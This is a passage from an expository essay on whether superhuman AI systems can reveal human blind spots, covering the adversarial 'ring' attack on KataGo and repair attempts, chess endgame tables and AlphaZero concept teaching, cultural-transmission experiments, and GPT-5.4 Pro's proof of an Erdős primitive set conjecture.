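That circle weakens the optimistic argument's assumption that people can tell what is better in a game by counting wins. Wins measure a program only against the opponents it has met. KataGo's reward in training was the actual result of each game, which is as well grounded as Silver and Sutton could ask for, but it played nearly all of those games against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot won't exploit it, so self-play can evidently create an echo chamber too.

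### The ring

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a group, which the opponent can only capture whole. Players call the empty points next to a group its liberties. A group with many liberties is usually not in immediate danger, but one with two is close to capture, and its owner should connect it to other stones of the same colour or capture some of the stones around it.

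The attacking program first places a few stones in one part of the board, where they look lost. KataGo surrounds them with a closed ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacking program places stones around the outside of the ring. The ring is now trapped between enemy stones inside and outside it, and its liberties are running out, but KataGo plays elsewhere. When the last liberty is filled, the entire ring comes off the board, a loss large enough to decide the game.

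In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo put its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacking program began setting up the inner stones on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring, and the game, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, its estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before. A person studying the game with KataGo would therefore have seen nothing in its estimate to suggest that the ring was in danger.

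Pelrine learned the method from the attacking program's game records and played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a customised KataGo run independently of the research team. He also won when he gave it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each examined 100,000 continuations per move. Others have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including FineArt.

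Some readers took these results to mean that the programs had never been superhuman. In the forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter objected that people had only carried out a strategy that another program found using a lot of computation. That is a fair point about who deserves credit, but the attack would be much less interesting if people couldn't carry it out. Pelrine understood the idea well enough to apply it in new games and against other programs, rather than memorising a sequence of moves. This is the kind of learning that optimists hope for, although what he learned about was a machine's mistake.

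### Why the programs misjudge it

In the same discussion, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, offers an explanation that he is over 70% confident is broadly right. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a long group's liberties, such a network has to add them up from stone to stone. One stone in effect receives a count of three liberties from the east, adds one of its own, and passes four to the west. This works on any group that has ends, but on a large ring the count can keep going round and include the same liberties again. If a ring has six liberties and the count goes round three times, the total comes to eighteen, and the group wrongly appears not to need rescuing.

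The best evidence for this comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. The score changed by at most one point, and the best next moves stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A notable one appears in top professional games only every few years. A network can therefore rely on the simple way of counting liberties, much as a person relies on an unexamined assumption, and be right almost all the time. Training puts little pressure on it to learn a harder method.

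Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before them. Wu had come closest. He writes in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that he had tested other programs on groups of this shape a couple of years earlier, and that they had a lot of trouble. But nobody knew that an opponent could deliberately create such positions in game after game. Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal the weakness, because players mostly give KataGo positions from ordinary games. The weakness also hardly affects the studies that used KataGo to measure professionals' progress, since errors in one game in a thousand barely change an average.

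### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board. He chose the first examples by hand and later added others that online players had found. By May 2023 the original attacking program lost all 50 test games against a KataGo that examined only 32 continuations per move. But after the researchers trained the attacking program further, against the repaired networks, it won 47% of its games against a KataGo that examined 4,096. It still won by capturing a ring, though in a slightly different way.

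In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three kinds of repair, training a new attack against each repaired program. The first was Wu's, which by then had run for much longer. For the second, they alternated between training the attack and training the defence for nine rounds, so the defending program faced a new version of the attack in each round. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind large language models, which can directly combine information from any two points on the board.

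| Repair | Continuations per move | New attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attacks capture rings. The team also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 continuations, but worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

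After the repairs, attacks took more computation to train and won less often than the original 97%. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computation to be practical. But the repairs did not give the networks a general grasp of rings. The new attacks differ from the old ones in where the ring lies, how large it is and what is inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to a person and hardly affect how difficult the defence is. A novice who has heard the danger explained once can watch for it anywhere on the board, whereas the networks seem to have learned one family of rings at a time.

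The transformer result also counts against part of Wu's explanation, because a transformer doesn't have to pass a count from neighbour to neighbour and it still misjudged rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. However, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), by Ju, Wu (a different Wu) and colleagues, makes it unlikely that self-play alone is the cause. They trained networks to imitate a million games between strong human players and tested them on 24 games supplied by Wang's team. The ordinary convolutional network was vulnerable to the ring attack 70% of the time. A hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer reduced this to 24%, but nobody had trained a new attack against the hybrid, and new attacks had defeated the other repairs.

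The weakness appears in both network designs, and in networks that learned from human games as well as those that learned from their own. Scarcity is the explanation that fits best, because large rings are rare in both kinds of game. But they are just as rare in the games that people play, and people don't misjudge them. A person can follow the wall round with a finger, notice that it has come back to where it started, and stop counting. In this case the programs differ from people more in the process they use than in the material they learned from.

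KataGo switched to transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but no test against ring attacks. Stronger play in ordinary positions is weak evidence that the weakness is gone, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the attack first beat it. Until someone trains a new attack against the new networks and it fails to beat them, it is safer to assume the weakness remains.

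### Whether each can correct the other

Machines may still lack some human habits, but this evidence shows that they have habits of their own, and that a superhuman program can make errors a beginner would avoid. An optimist can reply that this helps the case that machines can expose human assumptions, because if people and programs have different blind spots, each can expose the other's, and the two should do better together than either alone.

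Although KataGo overlooked the capture of a group that could fill a quarter of a full-sized board, it also helped people find a move they had missed on a 7-by-7 board. People had spent decades trying to work out perfect play on the smaller board, and for a long time many of them agreed that Black should win by nine points under Japanese rules. KataGo Books, a site that publishes the program's analysis of small boards, reports that in 2020 people working with KataGo found a cut for White that earlier attempts had all missed. Black's winning margin is now probably eight points.

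The reply is a good one, but the ring shows that such correction takes more than putting people and programs side by side. People had worked with KataGo for about three years without anyone exploiting the weakness. Finding it took a program that the researchers had built to look for failures, and then people who could recognise what it had found. Consulting another Go program would have helped little, because Leela Zero and two other independently trained programs all badly misjudged ring positions when Wu tested them.

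The analysts' mistake was also much easier to correct than KataGo's. Analysts could revise their view of the 7-by-7 board once they had seen the cut, while KataGo trained on rings for more than a year and still lost to new ones.

People could correct KataGo here because they could check its judgement themselves. Anyone who knows the rules can count a ring's liberties and see that the program's 99% estimate is wrong. But people have no comparable check on a long-range judgement like the one behind move 37. They are much less likely to notice any blind spot KataGo has in such judgements, which are the ones they most need its help with.

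## Chess: how much people can learn from a stronger player

KataGo gives players a move without a reason, and players hope to work out the reason with enough study. In chess, people have been able to try this with endgame tables, which are never wrong. An endgame table is a computed list of every position with some small set of pieces on the board, such as a king and two bishops against a king and a knight. For each position, it gives the result with perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach it.

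### A teacher that is never wrong

A program builds the table backwards from checkmate, where a king is under attack and has no way out. It first marks every position in which White has checkmated Black. Then it looks for positions where White, to move, can reach a marked one, and records them as wins in one move. Next come the positions where it is Black's turn and every legal move leads to a recorded win for White, so that Black can no longer escape. The program goes back and forth like this until a full pass finds nothing new. White can't force a win from any position that is still unmarked. If checkmate counts as 0, the number for every won position follows from its neighbours:

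White to move: n = 1 + the smallest n among the won positions White can reach

Black to move: n = the largest n among the positions Black can reach

This takes no chess knowledge, only patience. With two bishops against a knight, the two kings can stand in 462 ways if one ignores rotations and mirror images, and each of the other three pieces can stand on any of 64 squares:

462 × 64³ ≈ 121 million

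That count covers positions with one side to move, including some impossible ones that have two pieces on the same square. Someone who looked at one position a second, without sleeping, would need almost four years to see them all.

Chess writers thought they already knew how this ending went. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, with its king close by, and the bishops seem to have no way in. For more than a century the accepted view was that a defender who got there would draw. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs and one of the creators of the Unix operating system, computed the table and found that the bishops generally win. They can drive the defender out of the corner, and setting up again in another corner only delays the loss. The longest wins take 66 moves before White captures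 the knight or gives checkmate. (Under the rules a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so in a tournament the defender may still escape.)

The old belief came more from not searching far enough than from prejudice. People had studied the position, found no winning plan, and concluded that none existed. The endgame table's result is also unusually easy to trust, because anyone can compare an entry with the entries one move away.

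John Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, studied Thompson's results and tried to master the ending, in work connected with Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain. Roycroft could divide a long win into phases and describe roughly what each side was trying to do, but he did not learn to play the winning side reliably, even with the table to consult.

One likely reason is that the table ranks moves by how quickly they win. If one move wins in 41 moves and another in 42, the first is the perfect move, but there may be no idea behind the difference that a person could use in another position. A machine can be hard to learn from even when its only advantage is patience. In this ending, a person can check any step and still not follow the win, because there are so many steps and nothing to group them by.

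Michie called the range of reasoning that people can follow the "human window". A program can play an ending by looking up every position, which takes an enormous amount of memory and hardly any calculation, or by searching ahead from the rules alone, which takes very little memory and an enormous amount of calculation. People can't do either. They can remember a moderate number of patterns and work out a moderate number of steps, so a method they can use has to lie between the two. A method outside the window may be perfect and still be useless to a player without the machine.

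People can sometimes make a table's contents understandable. John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician, published three books between 1992 and 1995 that used Thompson's tables to explain more than twenty kinds of ending, and he expected such explanations to keep getting easier to follow. But Nunn had to find the patterns himself, and some endings may have few patterns.

### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

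A neural network is a more promising source of ideas than a table because it is far too small to store every position, so it has to rely on features that many positions share. Some of those features are familiar to human players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

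The overlap between human and machine concepts seems to be partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy drops to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play.

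Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, in order to teach them to people. Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, up to 16,384 in the layers they chose. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

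To find the weights, they compared plans. AlphaZero searches ahead before it moves, so for any position there is a line of play that it prefers and there are others that it considered and rejected. The researchers looked for weights v that score the preferred line at least as high as a rejected one at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the rejected line. For a plan meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Many sets of weights can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the set with the smallest total size. This tends to set most weights to zero and keep only the numbers that matter to the plan.

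The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 60% against the weaker. An idea that only the stronger version had learned came late in AlphaZero's training, so it is unlikely to be elementary.

Many of the resulting concepts are useless, because a set of weights can fit one position and no others. The researchers therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, from a point in training when it chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this version on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

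The researchers then filtered the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran AlphaZero's games and human grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

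The novelty filter is weaker than it sounds because it compares a concept with the games people have played, and those games may leave out things that people know but rarely get to use. In one layer, AlphaZero's games vary in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues treat this as a rough sign that AlphaZero has some concepts that people don't, though even if they are right, the surplus looks modest.

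### What four grandmasters learned

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to come before or after the teaching, and didn't tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

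| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the fourth only slightly. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. Given that split between concepts, it should be at least 0.3. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance, but it is much less certain than the published figure implies.

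Four players are a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Players who have just seen a dozen strange solutions know to expect more, and may start looking for odd moves without having learned any particular idea. Luchins's warning, "Don't be blind", had this effect on people stuck on the water jars. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the possibility, but reply that players of this standard routinely look for unobvious ideas. That's reasonable, but these players missed three-quarters of the puzzles at first, so they had plenty of room to look harder.

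The researchers also trained the pupil network on unrelated positions, which gave them a comparison they lacked for the grandmasters. They could run a similar test with people by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about other concepts. If those players improved just as much, it would suggest that the grandmasters had learned to expect surprising moves rather than the specific concepts they were shown.

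In one of the puzzles, White has a bishop to bring out. The grandmaster put it near the centre, as most textbooks would advise. AlphaZero moved it to a square where Black could chase it away by pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. After this detour, Black's pawn has moved and the black king is more exposed. In the continuation that AlphaZero calculated, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six by the usual count. The trade leaves White better off if the pawn has moved, but in a lost position if it hasn't. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

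Schut and colleagues speculate that players missed such ideas for two reasons. One is that people learn which ideas go with which kinds of position, so some ideas don't seem relevant in a given position. AlphaZero formed its own associations by self-play. It puts less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. The other reason is that people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be weak, tired or short of time, while AlphaZero was trained to play as well as possible.

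Only the first of these is an unexamined assumption. A player who prefers a plain move because it's easier to handle against a tired opponent may be right, just as counting points turned out to be sensible for human Go players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports cases where a player mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. These players had thought of the move, so their mistake, if it was one, was in judging it. The opening specialists tested by Bilalić and colleagues made the same kind of mistake.

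### Whether a group keeps a better solution

For an idea to change how a field works, people have to pass it on to others who never saw the machine. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, tested whether they do. They had 177 people play a game on small networks of six points joined by arrows. Each arrow was worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points, and players had 15 seconds to enter the eight-move route with the highest total they could find. In games like this, people tend to stop exploring a route once they see a large loss on it. Three moves worth −100, 140 and 140 total 180 points, compared with 60 for three moves worth 20 each, but a player who stops at the −100 misses the better route.

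The players formed chains of eight, in which each watched the previous player's solution before entering their own. The researchers ran two chains on each of 800 networks, one all human and one with an algorithm in the second position. They had tuned the algorithm to play about as well as a person but with the opposite bias, so that it readily accepted large losses. It copied the previous player's solution if its own was worse. Players didn't know whether they were watching a person or a program.

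On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in the all-human chains. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, small enough to be due to chance. From the fifth player onwards, the group had drifted back to its own habits and showed no sign of an advantage.

The players' copying explains much of this. Among solutions with equal scores, players repeated about 17% fewer of the algorithm's moves than of a person's. They can't have been prejudiced against machines, since they didn't know which solutions came from one. In the all-human chains, too, players copied a solution less closely if it contained more large losses. Avoiding large losses had kept people from finding the better route, and it also made them less likely to keep that route after seeing it.

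But groups don't always drift back. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were programs that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The best strategy was again to accept losses early, because these led to moves worth 400 points each. From the second generation on, people saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves and repeated them, then had to solve the network themselves. Every network was new, so remembering a route didn't help.

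In the generation right after the machines, 90% of players chose a machine as their teacher. The strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of the fifteen mixed populations and died out in the other six. In the populations without machines, one of 600 people discovered it, and four others learned it from them.

Unlike in the 2022 experiment, people could choose their teacher, repeated the teacher's moves before trying for themselves, and learned a general rule instead of a single route. It is hard to say which of these changes made the difference, but a computer simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues suggests that choosing the teacher mattered a great deal. When simulated learners copied a random member of the previous generation instead of the best one, adding machines no longer had a lasting effect.

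Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery will last among people if it is hard for people to find, possible for them to learn, and visibly better than what they had. The win with two bishops was hard to find and is visibly better, but people apparently can't learn it. Brinkmann and colleagues say that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, similarly solves its problem at a superhuman level but has not yet given people new intuitions about it. AlphaZero's chess ideas are harder to place. Grandmasters seem able to learn some of them, but the benefit of a quiet bishop move may not appear for many moves, and players see no score in the meantime. The experimenters also designed their networks around a strategy that can be stated in one sentence, which as far as anyone can tell isn't true of AlphaZero's ideas.

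### Understanding an idea or copying it

Brinkmann and colleagues asked players in the 2025 experiment to write down how they had approached the task. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of players mentioned deliberately accepting losses, while almost nobody did in the populations without machines. The next generation never saw these descriptions, so people had worked the idea out by watching and trying. The descriptions are better evidence of understanding than a high score, which people can reach by imitation.

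Putting an idea into words can't be the only test, though, because Go professionals may have learned to judge moves like move 37 without being able to explain them. Schut and colleagues have a similar difficulty explaining their concepts. They wrote the verbal descriptions themselves and warn that these may not capture the full idea, and that it may not be clear what two examples of the same concept have in common.

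Success on new cases is a better test, and both the grandmasters and the players in the 2025 experiment faced them. But someone following a crude rule can also succeed on new cases. A grandmaster might do better by choosing whichever plausible move looks least natural. In the network game, every network rewarded early losses, so a player who had learned only to take the loss would do as well as one who understood what the loss led to.

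A stricter test would include positions where the idea seems to apply but fails. With the bishop puzzle, a researcher could put Black's pawn back on its original square and ask whether White should still give up the queen. A player who has only learned that AlphaZero often makes surprising sacrifices will say yes, while one who understands the idea will say no and know that the pawn is the reason. Bilalić and colleagues tested the opening specialists' grasp of a human idea in much this way. Researchers could also test ideas from a machine like this, even ones that nobody can name, because the machine can evaluate the altered positions.

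As a step in this direction, Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. Morse already studies Go with KataGo in a similar way. A grandmaster working on the bishop puzzle could play the natural move, try the queen sacrifice, and find out why it loses.

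## Primitive sets: a first step that every mathematician took

A mathematical proof consists of reasons, so it ought to be much easier to learn from than a move in chess or Go. In April 2026 OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture that had gone unproved for 60 years. Its proof started with a different step from the one used in the main line of work on the conjecture, a step that goes back to 1935.

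The conjecture is about primitive sets, meaning sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {6, 10, 30} isn't, because 6 divides 30. The prime numbers form an infinite primitive set. So do the numbers with exactly two prime factors (4, 6, 9, 10 and so on), or with any other fixed number of them.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős measured the size of a primitive set A by adding up one term for each member:

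f(A) = the sum of 1 / (a log a) over every a in A

The logarithm is natural. For {6, 10, 15}, the terms are about 0.093, 0.043 and 0.025, and their sum is about 0.161. Erdős proved in 1935 that a single upper bound holds for all these sums, even those of infinite sets. He later conjectured that the primes have the largest sum, about 1.637, and Jared Lichtman proved it in 2022.

Much of the primes' total comes from small members, and the number 2 alone contributes 0.72. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of A is at least x, then f(A) is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The 1 can't be replaced by a smaller number, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors are all at least 2ᵏ, and the value of f for that set approaches 1 as k grows. Before 2026 the best proven bound was Lichtman's, about 1.399. The conjecture is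 number 1196 in the online catalogue of Erdős's problems maintained by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester.

### The step that people took

*A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (Lichtman, 2022) sets out the usual argument before improving on it. The argument first replaces log a in each term 1/(a log a) with log P(a), where P(a) is the largest prime factor of a. For a = 12, whose largest prime factor is 3, the term grows from 1/(12 log 12) ≈ 0.034 to 1/(12 log 3) ≈ 0.076. An overestimate is acceptable because the aim is an upper bound. The new term is useful because it is roughly e^γ ≈ 1.781 times the proportion of whole numbers that belong to a particular family, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The family consists of a itself and the numbers obtained by multiplying a by primes no smaller than P(a). For 12, these are 12 times each odd number (12, 36, 60, 84 and so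 on), or one whole number in 24.

If A is primitive, no number belongs to the families of two different members. The proportions therefore add up to at most 1, and f(A) is at most about 1.781.

Lichtman points out that the replacement loses the most when a is much larger than its largest prime factor. He recovered part of the loss by also using the second-largest prime factor, and so reached 1.399. In the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, he says he had long wanted to continue to the third-largest, the fourth-largest and so on, but every extra prime added a dimension to an optimisation problem, which became very complicated. He had been asking researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about it, with mixed results.

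He had even found the limit of the basic argument. It works equally well for a looser kind of set, in which one member may divide another as long as the second is outside the first one's family. The set {3, 6} qualifies, because 6 is 3 times 2, and 2 is smaller than 3. For these looser sets 1.781 is essentially the true maximum, so an argument that applies equally to both kinds of set can never lower the bound to 1. This limitation of the first step was in print by 2022, but people seem not to have questioned whether a proof had to start there.

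### A random route down through the divisors

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof relies on the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes. Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p (p itself, p², p³ and so on) and 0 for every other number. Added up over all the divisors of n, it always gives log n. For 12, the divisors that count are 2, 3 and 4:

Λ(2) + Λ(3) + Λ(4) = log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12

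Dividing each term by log 12 gives three fractions that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. In the version that Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) published in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, a random route steps from n down to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n:

| From 12, divide by | Arrive at | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44 |
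| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |

The same rule applies at each new number until the route reaches 1. From 4 it goes to 2 or 1 with equal probability, so the route 12, 4, 2, 1 has a probability of about 0.22. This process is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current position.

Every number on a route divides all the numbers before it. A route can therefore contain at most one member of a primitive set, since no member of such a set divides another. For example, a route from 12 may pass through 4 or 6, but not both.

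To get the bound, imagine sending a large amount of traffic down these routes from numbers between x and some enormous limit. Choose the starting points so that the traffic through each number n in that range is exactly 1/(n log n). This is possible because the chain nearly preserves that pattern by itself. The traffic that n receives from nq is

1/(nq log nq) × Λ(q)/log nq = Λ(q) / (nq log² nq)

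and a classical theorem of Mertens on the distribution of primes implies that these amounts, added up over all q, come to almost 1/(n log n). They never come to more, so traffic starting at n can make up the difference.

All of this traffic must at some point step from a number that is at least x to one below x, and it does so only once. By the same calculation, a number n below x receives about 1/(n log x) directly from numbers at or above x. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to x is about log x, so the total traffic is

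(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) / log x ≈ log x / log x = 1

The traffic through the members of A adds up to f(A). Since no route passes through more than one member, f(A) can't exceed the total, which is about 1. The error is at most a constant divided by log x, so it shrinks to zero as x grows, which the conjecture requires.

Alexeev and colleagues also describe the older argument as a chain. It always divides n by its largest prime factor, so it goes from 12 to 4, 2 and 1. They call this the Mertens chain and say that, in retrospect, it can be seen as implicit in much of the earlier work. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of the paper's authors, explains its defect in a blog post with the same title. Always removing the largest prime, Tao (2026) writes, increasingly selects numbers whose largest prime is smaller than expected. As a result, the chain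 preserves a pattern close to 1/(n log P(n)) instead of 1/(n log n), and switching between the two introduces the factor of 1.781. The new chain favours the largest prime but doesn't always remove it, which eliminates the bias.

This case fits Feyerabend's claim that people find prejudices by contrast well. Specialists had used the Mertens chain for decades, but they described it as a chain only once they had a second one to compare it with. Unlike move 37, this proof came with the theory behind it.

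### Whether people or the model used probability

The shared first step was to describe each number by its size and its largest prime factor, and ignore its other factors. Press accounts describe the step differently and contradict one another. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that people had begun by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability, while GPT kept to the original language. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) gives a similar account. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, the model introduced probability.

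Both versions are partly true. The older argument used a kind of probability, the proportion of whole numbers that fall in a family, but its chain was not random. The new chain is random, although Alexeev and colleagues also rewrite the proof as a flow through a network, without using probability. So the use of probability doesn't distinguish the human approach from the machine's.

Tao's own first description also needed correcting. He wrote on Bloom's page, in a remark quoted by heise online, that people's first step had been to transfer the problem to a continuous setting. Another participant objected that the arguments of Erdős and Lichtman looked discrete throughout. Tao then restated the difference, saying that the earlier arguments had tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new ones track all its prime factors.

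He still thought there was a shared mistake. People "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", he told Scientific American for *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, and he suspected "some kind of mental block". The Einstellung effect apparently held back a whole community, though a small one. The familiar step kept producing results, so people had little reason to look elsewhere. Lichtman and Carl Pomerance used it in 2019 to lower the bound for all primitive sets to 1.781, and Lichtman's proof about the primes used a refinement of it.

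### From raw output to a usable proof

Liam Price, a 23-year-old in England with no advanced training in mathematics, prompted the model. He was giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT on a Monday afternoon and didn't know this one's history. The model took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price sent the result to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was unusual and alerted the experts.

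Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out its meaning. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts that he and Nat Sothanaphan interpreted the argument and rewrote it in readable form. Tao complained on Bloom's page that AI proofs tend to dwell on routine steps and fail to stress the original ones. A reader who doesn't know the field can't easily tell which line matters.

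The proof could be checked without relying on anyone's taste. The start-up Math Inc. used its program Gauss to translate a version of it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) later used a team of AI agents to formalise this result and two others from the paper by Alexeev and colleagues. The result was also clearly better than the old one, because it lowered the bound from 1.399 to 1, the lowest possible value.

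Tao divides the work into generating a proof, verifying it, and digesting it, which means explaining it and relating it to what people already know. AI made the first two steps very fast. Digesting the proof took eight authors about three weeks, and what they released on 4 May was still a work in progress.

### What else the method proved

Studying the proof also led to new theorems, and people and models shared the work in different ways. One theorem concerns infinite sequences in which each number divides the next. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had shown that such a sequence exists in any set of whole numbers that is dense enough by a measure based on the same 1/(a log a), and estimated how many terms it must have. They suspected their estimate was too low by a factor of 1.781. The new chain removes that factor too.

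| Result | Status before | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of large numbers (problem 1196) | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proof alone |
| Sequences in which each number divides the next (problem 1217) | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proof alone |
| The primes have the largest sum (problem 164) | Proved in 2022 | Assisted with a shorter proof; people contributed the chain and two key inequalities |
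| Among primitive sets of even numbers, {2} has the largest sum | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| Among primitive sets of numbers built from given odd primes, with at least k prime factors each, those with exactly k have the largest sum | Open | An early GPT-5.5 Pro helped |

The human authors wrote and reviewed the final versions of all these proofs. They often had to adapt the chain, because it sometimes divides by a prime power such as 4 and so skips a set it has to meet. For instance, a step from 12 to 3 skips the numbers with exactly two prime factors.

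Alexeev and colleagues could not use the method to recover the sharpest known form of one classical bound, and they do not yet see how to apply it to a related question of Erdős's about real numbers, where nothing corresponds to divisibility. But Przemek Chojecki, working with GPT-5.4, has already used similar methods to settle Erdős problem 858, and Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky have found analogues of the results for polynomials and for permutations.

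People can therefore apply what the machine found to problems it was never given. Its importance is less certain. Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", which he would not say of earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Tao thinks it is too early to judge the result's long-term significance.

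### Whether the model reasoned differently

Both main ingredients of the proof came from people. Number theorists routinely use the von Mangoldt function. The random chain comes from combinatorics, where Lubell used one in 1966, the year of the conjecture, to study families of sets in which no set contains another. He starts with the full set and removes elements at random, one at a time. The resulting sequence can meet such a family at most once, for the same reason that a chain of divisors meets a primitive set at most once. Alexeev and colleagues say one can view their arguments as generalisations of his.

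This looks like a known tool applied in a new place. Breadth of reading would explain how the model knew the tool, but it doesn't fully explain why the model used it when the specialists hadn't, since they also knew the von Mangoldt function.

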